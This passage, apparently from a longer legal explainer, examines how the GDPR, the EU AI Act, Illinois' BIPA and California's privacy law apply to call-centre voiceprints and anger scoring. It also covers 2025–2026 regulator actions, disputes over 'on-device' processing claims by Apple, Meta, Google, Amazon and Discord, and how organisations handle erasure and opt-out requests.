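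It is also unclear what counts as lawful training. Jameson points out that none of the Article 9 exceptions for special-category data fits model development neatly. In draft guidelines on collecting data from the web, the Board suggests that special-category data gathered by accident may fall outside the prohibition, case by case, on four conditions:

1. The processing resembles that of a search engine.
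2. The developer did not intend to collect such data.
3. It was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the collection would capture them.
4. The developer takes measures to stop their dissemination.

A vendor that trains a speech model on podcasts in which people mention their illnesses might satisfy the last three conditions. The first looks difficult to meet, because an anger detector does not help people find web pages. A careful deployer would therefore ask what the vendor filtered out as well as where the recordings came from.

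### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which must manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and have the system assessed before selling it. Providers of biometric systems, including emotion recognition, may carry out this assessment themselves only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do it.

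The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity, so these duties apply to the call centre's anger score but not to its voice check. The GDPR, however, is stricter about the voice check than about the score.

Article 26 will apply to deployers of high-risk systems from December 2027. The call centre will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and tell the vendor and the authorities about serious risks. It will also have to tell customers if the tool helps to make decisions about them, which would probably include ranking whom to call back first. This notice is in addition to the one telling them that emotion recognition is running.

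The call centre must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Budapest Bank kept its emotion scores for 45 days. A call centre that deleted its logs after 45 days would need to give a reason based on the GDPR. If it instead kept every caller's score for six months, it might have to explain why logs containing less personal data would not be enough.

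Two kinds of impact assessment can apply. The GDPR requires a controller to assess high-risk processing before it starts, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions for this. Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, mainly from public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city's benefits hotline would need this second assessment before scoring callers' anger, but a shoe shop's hotline would not.

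### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on the system | An outsourcing firm licenses the anger tool and sells it to clients under its own brand |
| Modifies the system substantially | The call centre retrains the tool on its own calls in a way that the vendor's assessment did not foresee |
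| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The call centre tells a general-purpose speech model to rate how angry callers sound |

In the branding case, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract. Changing the purpose is the easiest to do by accident, since an employee can do it with one sentence of instructions. The call centre would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and an assessment for a model it did not build.

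The original provider must cooperate with the new provider, including by supplying information and the technical access that can reasonably be expected. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If a model developer's terms forbid emotion recognition, a call centre that uses the model for it anyway will therefore have a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

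A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The fine goes to the state. A customer can complain to the authorities, but the Act gives her no compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will make developers liable for some harm from defective products, mainly injury, damaged property and destroyed data, which don't include the taking of a voiceprint without consent.

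### Vendors in Illinois

BIPA's consent rule applies to any private company that obtains biometric data. The law doesn't mention vendors, and Illinois courts have disagreed about whether the rule covers a supplier that has no direct contact with the people whose fingers it scans.

In *Bernal v. ADP* (2019), a state trial judge dismissed a worker's consent claim against the supplier of his employer's fingerprint clock. The judge thought it close to absurd to make a supplier collect signatures from another company's employees. In *Figueroa v. Kronos* (2020), workers alleged that Kronos, which supplied their employers' clocks, obtained and stored their biometric data and passed it to data-centre operators. A federal judge let the case proceed, reasoning that nothing in the Act limited the duty to employers and that Kronos could have refused to supply its clocks unless the employers obtained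 consent on its behalf. Kronos later settled for about $15.3 million.

The *Figueroa* reasoning resolves the practical objection in *Bernal*, because one form can name both companies. But it doesn't apply to every supplier. In *Heard v. Becton, Dickinson*, the judge held that a company must take an active step to obtain the data, so a vendor that sells a clock but never receives a scan is in much the same position as the phone makers.

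A vendor that hosts the data must also publish its own retention policy and destroy the data on time. The three-year limit runs from the person's last interaction with "the private entity". A worker has no obvious dealings with her employer's software supplier, so it is uncertain when the supplier's three years begin, and the safe course is to count from her last scan.

### One customer under three laws

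Suppose a retailer's call centre serves customers in Ireland and Illinois. The vendor stores their voiceprints, scores their anger and keeps some clips to train its own anger model. The retailer and the vendor have the following duties.

| | GDPR | AI Act | BIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs? | Call centre; vendor as well for its training | Call centre, about the anger score | Both, and one form can cover both |
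| Who takes the refusal? | Call centre for the voice check and score; vendor for training | Nobody, since the Act gives no opt-out | Both need a signed release before collecting the voiceprint |
| Who erases? | Call centre orders the vendor to delete; vendor answers for its own training clips | Nobody on request | Each company that holds the voiceprint |
| Who pays? | Either may owe the full loss, then claim from the other | Each may be fined for breaking its own duties | Each for its own violations |

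When a customer in Ireland writes "delete everything you have of my voice" to a call centre, the request starts two processes. The call centre must erase the voiceprint and any scores it no longer has grounds to keep, and the vendor must carry out that erasure on its instructions. But the vendor is the controller for the training clips, so the call centre can't order it to delete them. It can only inform the vendor, as Article 19 requires, and the vendor decides whether to delete them. The customer may receive two answers, or only a confirmation from the call centre while the vendor still holds the clips.

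The Illinois customer has no comparable right under BIPA to request deletion, but she can sue without proving harm. Suppose neither company obtained a release. The call centre collected her voiceprint and disclosed it to the vendor, which also collected it and disclosed it to the company that hosts its servers. If a court treats these as four negligent violations, she can claim up to $4,000, half from each company. For 2,000 customers the maximum is $8 million, although judges may award less. Irish customers whose voiceprints were taken without consent would have to show that this had harmed them to win compensation.

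The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost. A call centre with little bargaining power often has to accept the vendor's standard terms, which may cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The cap does not bind customers, who never signed the contract, so the call centre pays any amount above it.

### What regulators are doing in 2026

Regulators can save deployers some of this trouble by dealing with developers directly. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. All ten develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The ICO had chosen 11 companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, according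 to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, be open about their processing, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). These duties already exist under the UK GDPR, so any improvement depends on how each company meets them. Anthropic has rewritten its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple will describe its purposes and exclusion filters in its privacy documents and its legitimate interest assessment, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change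 course*.

A deployer could use such details for the checks in Opinion 28/2024, although companies don't have to publish their legitimate-interest assessments. The ICO also conceded that current training practices make it technically challenging to comply with UK law, and it is raising this with the government. This is awkward for a deployer, which has to decide whether a model is lawful when the regulator itself isn't sure how a developer could fully comply.

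In a May plan for the government, the ICO (2026) listed a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents among its work for the coming year. Its call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November, was addressed to deployers as well as developers.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2026 it published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, when it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, including facial recognition (Data Protection Commission, 2026). According to Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for a quarter of the Commission's contacts with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all contacts.

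The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary. Companies show the regulator a product before launch, and the regulator tries to influence the design. Most of these talks ended in recommendations. The regulator can also act faster. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop. Voluntary talks take place before a product has harmed anyone, but the public sees little of them and has to trust that companies follow the advice.

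Ireland's Data Protection Commission ordered the Department of Social Protection to stop processing biometric data for its SAFE 2 identity registration within nine months unless it could establish a valid lawful basis, as the commission noted when it published its annual report for 2025. The department matched applicants' faces to prevent them from registering twice. As the deployer, it was responsible for finding a lawful basis, regardless of who had written the matching software.

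Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents read on a user's behalf. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that they had committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. No deployer could have obtained these commitments alone. Someone who writes to the user of such an agent has probably never heard of the agent, much like a friend whose face a phone measures in someone else's photograph. Several of the companies also promised not to train on special-category data, and talks on that continue.

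### The deployer's complaint

Deployers can fairly complain that the law makes them responsible for a product they can't inspect. A call centre that uses a voice check has to explain it to customers, assess its risks, and check where the training data came from, but it sees only a login page and a sales brochure. If it asks for error rates on older callers or people with speech disorders, the vendor may reply that these are confidential. Article 28 of the GDPR gives it a right to audits, but large suppliers commonly offer a summary by an outside auditor instead, and a small client lacks the bargaining power to insist on more. The European Data Protection Board says in its guidelines on controllers and processors that unequal bargaining power is no excuse for accepting terms that break the law.

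Developers reply that their training methods are trade secrets, which the AI Act protects even when it requires suppliers to share information. They add that opening a shared system to one client may expose other clients' data, and that inspecting a model might not help much because an auditor can learn little from its weights. They also argue that only the client can tell its customers the purpose, because the developer doesn't know how each client will use the tool.

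Some companies also gave security as a reason for saying little, telling the Irish regulator that criminals could evade a fraud detection tool if they learned that it existed or how it worked. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that some had withheld information for such reasons, and that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency issues. The regulator responded that explaining afterwards, however fully, can't replace telling people before the processing starts.

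Security is a good reason to withhold some details of a voice check. Publishing the exact acceptance threshold, for example, would help someone with a cloned voice. But telling callers that the check exists helps a fraudster little, since enrolled customers have to be told anyway. A fraudster also gains little from knowing where the training recordings came from, how long the vendor keeps voiceprints or which companies host them. These are the facts a deployer needs most, and a vendor can share the more sensitive ones under a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy is likewise a strong reason to withhold how a model was built, but a weak one to withhold where it got other people's voices.

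### Binding processors to design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers, but not processors, to build data protection into their processing by design and by default. The Council of the European Union's May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus would extend this duty to processors for the services they offer, as far as it relates to their own obligations. The controller would remain solely responsible for deciding the purposes and means of processing.

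The difference would show in a case like Budapest Bank's, where the bank had no technical way to act on an objection. Today the regulator can order the bank to fix that. Under the draft, if an outside supplier ran the analysis, the regulator could also ask the supplier why its service had no way to switch off the analysis for a single caller. The supplier might have to provide a deletion command and keep training on clients' calls off by default. This would help small deployers most, because they can't negotiate such features themselves.

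The duty would not reach a developer that sells software and never handles the data, because that developer is not a processor. A vendor could avoid the duty by having the call centre install the anger tool on its own machines. This often protects callers better, because their recordings stay with the call centre, but the call centre then has to make do with the design it bought. Until the Omnibus becomes law, a deployer that wants an off switch has to ask for one before signing the contract.

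## From 2025: saying where the processing happens

A call centre can ask its vendor where the recordings go and write the answer into the contract, but its customers know only what it tells them, for example in a privacy notice, help page or advertisement promising that "your voice never leaves your phone". Since 2025, several large companies have moved processing from people's devices to servers or had to defend claims that it stayed on the device.

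### What a company has to disclose

No general statute in the EU or the United States requires a company to use the words "on-device" or "cloud". Any duty to disclose where processing happens comes from rules written for other purposes, and those rules do not cover every case.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from a person to tell them, among other things, the purpose, the recipients or kinds of recipient, any transfer outside the EU and the storage period. A processor counts as a recipient, so a call centre that uses a vendor's servers must at least mention that kind of supplier. A company's own servers do not count, so if the call centre moved its anger scoring from an app to its own data centre in Dublin, it might have no new recipient, transfer or purpose to announce. A regulator would then have to rely on the general principle of transparency in Article 5,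 and its case would be strongest if the company had told customers that the scoring was local.

In Illinois, a company can give the full written notice that BIPA requires without saying whether the data are on a phone or a server.

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom, the video-meeting company, of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access meetings. A company that falsely claimed to process data on-device could face the same charge.

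| Law | What the company must state | When it may be able to leave out the location |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Purpose, recipients, transfers, storage period | It uses its own servers inside the EU |
| BIPA | Collection or storage, purpose, duration | Nearly always, though sending data to an outside host needs consent |
| FTC Act | Nothing specific, but its claims must not mislead | It makes no claim that the omission would distort |

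These laws therefore deal better with false statements than with silence. A company that promises local processing takes on a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. In the Samsung case, the policy's statement that the company "may collect" biometrics did not help the plaintiffs.

State wiretapping law sometimes applies when a company doesn't disclose where it processes calls. Duane Morris (2025) describes *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, in which a woman who ordered a pizza by phone alleged that the restaurant's AI supplier routed the call through its own servers and recorded her name, address and card details without her knowledge. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let her claims against the supplier proceed. A call centre that sends live calls to a vendor therefore has good reason to tell customers before they start talking.

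App stores come closest to a general label for where processing happens, but their labels can mislead too. Apple's privacy labels don't count data as "collected" if an app sends it to a server and the developer keeps it no longer than needed to answer the request. An app could upload a caller's voice, score it and delete it immediately, and still carry the label "Data Not Collected".

### What can leave a "local" product

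*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that when AI is built into an operating system, running a model on the phone determines only where one computation happens. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, examined public documentation for two Apple systems, one Android system and Microsoft's Recall, which takes screenshots of a PC so that its owner can search them later. They could not establish that any of the four adequately notifies people when it passes data elsewhere. They tested no devices, so the systems may give notices that the companies have not documented.

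Microsoft's statement that Recall stores and analyses its screenshots without the cloud is true but incomplete. Chung and Badhe point out that requests for information about web pages, screenshots that users attach to feedback, and diagnostic reports each take a separate route.

The call centre's app could have similar exits even if it keeps the voiceprint on the customer's phone.

| Data | How it can leave |
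|---|---|
| Raw audio | The app wrongly detects its wake word, or passes a request that the local model can't handle to a server |
| Voiceprint | The app copies it to the customer's new phone, or the phone includes it in a cloud backup |
| Scores | The app reports "match 0.96" or "anger 0.8" to the call centre |
| Crash logs | A report contains whatever was in memory when the app failed, possibly including audio |

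Smart speakers listen for their wake word locally and send audio to a server once they detect it, so a false activation also sends audio off the device. In 2020 Daniel Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes twice to speakers in the US and the UK, without using the wake words. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour. At that rate, four hours of television a day would cause nearly four false activations.

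In a broader 2019 study, Jingjing Ren and colleagues ran more than 34,000 experiments on 81 internet-connected home devices and found that 72 of them contacted at least one party other than the manufacturer, such as a cloud host. Researchers can use such measurements to see where a device sends data, but when the traffic is encrypted, they may be unable to tell a harmless status report from a voiceprint.

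Traffic measurements also miss analysis that an app does on the phone without sending any data. In 2024 Jack West and colleagues took apart the software in TikTok and Instagram and found models running on users' phones. TikTok's models estimated age and gender from faces, and Instagram's could detect more than 500 visual concepts in pictures.

An accurate notice for the call centre's app would therefore be longer than a slogan: "Your voiceprint stays on this phone and we leave it out of backups. We receive the result of each voice check and keep it for 30 days. Crash reports contain no audio. We record calls on our servers." An engineer could test each of these statements, and any update that made one untrue would require a new notice before installation.

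### Sealed cloud servers

Phones can run only small models. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a 2024 paper on AI in private messaging, treats this as the main limit on local processing and notes that the largest models need far more memory and computing power than a laptop has. Apple, Meta and Google have built sealed servers, which are meant to read a request only while answering it and to keep even the company's own staff out.

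Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for its version, which Apple introduced in 2024. The servers must keep nothing after they answer, technical measures must enforce this, staff must have no special access, nobody may be able to single out one user's requests, and outsiders must be able to check the system. A request passes through four steps:

1. The phone proves that it is eligible and receives a pass. Apple signs the pass "blind", a method that prevents it from connecting the pass with the owner later.
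2. The phone exchanges the pass for single-use tokens. A relay run by another company forwards this traffic and the later requests, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. The phone checks a signed fingerprint of each server's software, called an attestation, against a public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed fingerprint can read it.
4. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. It changes the keys to its disk at every restart, so any data left there become unreadable.

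The fingerprint proves that a server is running the published software if the chip producing it is sound, but someone still has to study the software to establish that it is harmless. Apple publishes the finished programs and part of the source code, but researchers can't rebuild the programs from source and confirm that they match. Users also have to trust that the relay and Apple don't combine their information.

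Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the system from the user's side in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by reverse-engineering the software on a Mac and an iPhone. The devices did use the published protocol, and the answers showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. But the servers were less strict than Apple's documents suggested. They accepted tokens from a different Mac, accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times, and did not check the signature on the pass. None of this let the researchers read anyone's requests, but it showed that outsiders can find differences between the description and the running system only where they can probe it. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

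The same researchers found that the operating system decides whether to use the cloud, without telling the user, and offers no setting for local processing only. Of 14 features they tested on macOS 15.4, seven used the cloud. Proofreading a text ran on the Mac, while summarising it used the cloud. Users can export a report of past requests, but this doesn't help them decide beforehand whether to send a text.

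A service can also keep its name when the place of processing changes. Customers who agreed to "Private Cloud Compute" in 2024 were agreeing to processing on Apple's own hardware in Apple's own buildings. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel chips, for its most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same five requirements and states that Apple keeps control of the software, but it adds that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer preview.

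### What auditors found in the rival systems

WhatsApp's messages are encrypted so that Meta can't read them, which makes it hard to offer AI summaries. Meta (2025) describes a design much like Apple's, in which the phone checks the server's software against an outside log before sending messages encrypted with a temporary key. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log and another, Fastly, runs a relay, so Meta isn't the only company vouching for those parts.

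The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the server loaded a settings file after the system had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used that file to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave reasons for each.

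Google's *Private AI Compute* is a cloud service, but the company's announcement describes it as handling "the same type of sensitive information you might expect to be processed on-device", which blurs the line between device and cloud more than its rivals do. Google paid NCC Group for 100 person-days of review, including writing the public summary. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found no serious hole, though their review excluded the phone apps and the underlying platform that isolates data inside ordinary processors. They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data if it decided to. They thought this unavoidable because the chips have to process readable data, and existing methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for AI models.

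Owners of Google's Pixel phones can see Private AI Compute requests in the network log in their settings. Like the report Apple's users can export, the log is useful to people who check it, but it does not warn them before their data leave the phone.

A sealed server is an improvement on an ordinary one, but a voiceprint sent to it has still left the phone, and a notice should make that clear. Such a server would also probably fail the sole-control test in the EU's draft Digital Omnibus, because the auditors' conclusion about Google suggests that its operator would still be technically able to read the data.

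### Alexa's lost setting

Amazon's Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* dates this on-device option to 2021. The speaker converted speech to text and sent the text to Amazon, so even with this setting, processing was only partly local. In March 2025 Amazon emailed the setting's users to say it would end on 28 March.

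Amazon gave two reasons for ending local processing on Echo devices. Its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud, and fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen local processing, according to KIRO 7. The first reason is sound for the new assistant but does not explain why people who wanted only timers and music had to give up local processing. The second is weak evidence of what people wanted, because the setting was off by default and Amazon offered it only on a few models, in English, in the United States.

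According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, if users did nothing, Amazon switched them to "Don't save recordings". Under the similarly named old setting, Amazon never received the audio, but now it receives the audio and promises to delete it. US authorities accused Amazon in 2023 of sometimes failing to delete recordings. Jackson (2025) reports in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that the change also disabled voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking, for these users.

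Amazon gave notice before the change, and nothing suggests that its email was false. Transparency rules do little for a speaker's owner when the maker truthfully announces that it will end a protection. She can accept the change or unplug a device that she bought partly because of the setting.

### Face scans for age checks

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, began testing age checks in 2025. A user could either upload an identity document or record a short video of their face, from which software estimated their age. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans*, quotes a Discord spokesperson as saying that the scan ran on the device, "which means there is no collection of any biometric information".

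The second half of that sentence doesn't always follow from the first. The inference fits Illinois law after the Samsung ruling, if Discord and its vendor had no access to the scan. In Europe, a regulator could still treat Discord as the controller, because it decided that the check would take place and received the result.

In February 2026 Discord announced that it would extend the checks worldwide and repeated that face scans never left the device. Fortune (2026) found a deleted version of Discord's help page that told UK users they might be part of an experiment in which another company, Persona, processed their information. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Persona could store what users submitted for up to seven days.

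Discord replied that it had run a limited test in the UK in January, that it had dropped Persona, and that all the data had been deleted. Biometric Update quotes Discord's new rule that partners must estimate age entirely on the phone, a standard that "Persona did not meet". Discord came close to conceding that some UK users' scans had left their phones. If the test ended before the announcement, the general claim may have been true when Discord made it. But the help page still described the experiment on 13 February, and a user who read only the general claim would not have known to look there.

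The help page named the recipient and the storage period, both of which the UK GDPR requires. Discord's mistake was to contradict them in the more prominent message. Under the FTC's test for deception, a correction on a page few people open doesn't normally cure a misleading headline.

Discord postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of 2026. Privacy International's *Discord pushes back age verification after security risks revealed* argues that such checks create a tempting store of data whose safety users can't judge, and notes that researchers found some of Persona's code exposed on the internet. That objection is strongest for identity documents and for scans on a vendor's server. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service supplier might have exposed the identity photographs of about 70,000 users.

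The current wording is more careful. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says both that the scan runs on the phone and that Discord receives only the person's age group.

### Recordings from smart glasses

Camera glasses make it harder to tell where processing happens because the same device keeps some recordings local and uploads others. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses send photographs to the wearer's phone, but they send pictures and questions for the AI assistant to Meta's servers. In April 2025, a month after Amazon's change, Meta told owners that they could no longer opt out of voice recording storage. Meta could keep the recordings for up to a year to improve its products, unless the owner deleted them or turned off the voice command.

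In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that workers at a contractor in Kenya were labelling material from the glasses, including intimate scenes. Customers in the United States sued Meta in March, alleging that its advertising had promised them privacy and control. Meta did mention in its terms that people might review what users shared with the assistant. As in the Discord dispute, the fuller account was in a document that fewer people read. The people in front of the camera had no notice, and the small light on the frame doesn't show whether a picture will stay on the wearer's phone.

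### Two voiceprint suits against Meta

How much a general notice protects a company depends on the law it is sued under. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, sued Meta under an anti-hacking law, alleging that it had taken his voiceprint when he made a call with its Messenger app. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found Robinson had agreed to the use of his personal data when he signed up.

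Delgado, an Illinois user, made a similar allegation about Facebook and Messenger under BIPA, and her case is ongoing (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Meta first relied on its terms here too, arguing that they made California law apply (U.S. District Court, 2024). It later argued that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta without a trial. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, she found a genuine dispute over whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that made identification possible.

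Both users accepted Meta's terms and complained of much the same conduct. Broad terms can give a company the permission it needs under an anti-hacking law, but BIPA requires that the user receive a specific written notice and sign a release. Neither law would have required Meta to disclose whether software analysed the call on the phone or on a server. In the Illinois case, though, the location of the analysis could help decide whether Meta obtained anything that BIPA covers.

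### What people understand

Notices work only if readers draw the right conclusions from them, and owners of smart speakers often don't know how their recordings are handled. Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in 2019. Almost half did not know that the companies kept their recordings permanently or that owners could review them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, asked 412 Chinese users of smart home assistants to rate the privacy risk of different data flows from 1 to 7, and interviewed 40 of them. The average rating was 4.59 for data kept locally, 4.66 for data shared within the provider and 4.85 for data that went to other companies. Perceived risk also rose clearly when data left the home network for the internet. But the differences between the averages are small, and even data kept locally scored above the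 middle of the scale.

In the same study, people who were told that data were encrypted rated sending them over the internet as no riskier than keeping them at home. Some interviewees realised that encryption in transit does nothing to limit what the receiving company can do with the data, but the ratings suggest that many others did not. A company that describes an ordinary upload as "encrypted" may therefore reassure its customers more than the facts justify. A promise of anonymity helped much less when the data went to third parties, because participants doubted that anyone would keep it.

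Surveys can also treat a question that doesn't say where data go as a question about on-device processing. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) asked people in the United States and Germany about augmented-reality glasses and phones, and compared data that stay on the device with data that reach an app's cloud, friends, colleagues or the public. But the on-device version of the question mentioned neither sharing nor staying on the device. The answers show how people react when they aren't told where data go, which is the usual situation, but they can't show what people understand "on-device" to mean.

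A better test shows people a concrete account and measures what changes. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), participants stated their expectations, saw a report of either high or low advertising traffic from a smart home device they owned, and then rated their trust and intention to keep using it. The researchers chose the traffic figures to create a contrast, so the experiment measures reactions to a disclosure, not what the devices send. Before publishing a notice, a company could run a simpler version by showing the draft to a few dozen customers and asking which of their data they think the company can read. If most answer "none" and the company holds their recordings, it should rewrite the notice.

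## 2025 and 2026: how opt-out and erasure requests are answered

Under the GDPR, a customer who asks a call centre to erase her voiceprint should normally get a reply within a month. Regulators and researchers have recently studied how often organisations follow such rules. Most of their evidence is about ordinary personal data, such as names, addresses and browsing records, so it applies to voiceprints only indirectly.

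### What European organisations told regulators

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities jointly examined how controllers handle erasure requests. They translated a common questionnaire into 20 languages and sent it to controllers of their choice. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 only gathered facts. The EDPB combined the results in its February 2026 report.

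Of the 7,943 controllers that the authorities contacted, 764 answered, and more than half of those were public bodies. Four authorities that wrote to very large numbers of controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, while the others that ran fact-finding exercises had rates of at least 60%. The Board's possible explanations include that controllers feared prompting an investigation or had no procedure to describe. The organisations with the worst practices therefore had the most reason not to reply, so the answers probably make compliance look better than it is.

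Nearly two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Most of the controllers had received no erasure request in two years, so many were describing how they would handle one.

Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or outdated. Thirteen found that controllers gave people too little information about the right to erasure. Some controllers refused requests without giving reasons, and others applied the legal exceptions automatically. Some thought it was enough to let users delete an account or app, although they kept the users' data in their internal systems. For example, a call centre could close a customer's online account but leave her voiceprint on the vendor's server.

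Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. The Board accepts that an organisation may have good reason not to alter a backup, since backups protect against ransomware. But it expects the organisation to record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Otherwise a call centre recovering from an attack could bring back every voiceprint it had erased since the last backup.

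Many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it, but some only masked part of the record or replaced the name with a code, which does not make the data anonymous. For example, a voiceprint would still identify a customer after her name was removed.

The Board's recommendations are not binding. It advises controllers to:

- write a procedure with deadlines and named responsibilities
- map where they store personal data
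- train the staff who receive requests
- record their reasons for refusing

It also praises controllers that test their staff with fake requests. The fines it cites are small. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. A Finnish court reduced a parking company's €75,000 fine, imposed partly for keeping data too long, to €70,000.

The controllers answered a questionnaire about their own procedures. Even an honest answer may describe a procedure that staff don't follow, and the answers don't show whether a particular record was erased. The authorities also chose their samples differently (the Danish authority surveyed online casinos, for example), so the percentages don't represent European organisations as a whole. The report gives no separate results for biometric data.

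### How California's rights fit together

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets larger businesses collect most personal data without consent, and lets people stop some uses afterwards. The state's regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now calls itself CalPrivacy. Suppose the customer lives in California, and the call centre has made a voiceprint of her and sold recordings of her calls to a data company.

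A person can ask the call centre to delete their data. The call centre has 45 calendar days to answer and can extend this by another 45. It may refuse if it reasonably needs the data for security, and it could easily argue that it needs a voiceprint for this reason.

Since 2023 she has also had a right to limit the use of her sensitive data, including biometric data processed to identify her. A business that uses such data beyond a list of permitted purposes must offer a link for refusing the other uses and comply with a refusal within 15 business days. The permitted purposes include preventing fraud and providing a service the customer would reasonably expect. The call centre could keep checking her voice, but it would have to stop using the voiceprint to work out her age for advertisers.

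A browser can send an opt-out on a user's behalf. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, traces the idea to Do Not Track, a signal proposed in 2009 that every major browser adopted but no law made binding. Its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), has legal force in California, where the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case partly about its failure to honour the signal. Colorado has required businesses to respect such signals since 2024, and several other states recognise them.

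The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) sets out the current rules and planned changes. A business that receives an opt-out signal from a browser, such as Global Privacy Control (GPC), must stop selling data linked to that browser or sharing them for targeted advertising, and may not demand more information first. If it knows who the person is, it must also apply the opt-out to that person. A telephone call carries no browser signal, but if a customer has logged in to a retailer's website with GPC switched on, the retailer should also stop selling recordings of her calls. It doesn't have to delete anything in response to the signal.

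On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) began formal rulemaking that would expressly name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to obey a signal before they load advertising trackers. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. A separate law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires browsers to offer an easy opt-out signal from January 2027.

The call centre's buyer may be a data broker, a business that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one request to all registered brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It works in four steps:

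1. The customer confirms that she lives in California and enters details such as her name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. She can add others, including her phone's advertising identifier.
2. Since 1 August 2026, each broker has had to collect new requests at least every 45 days.
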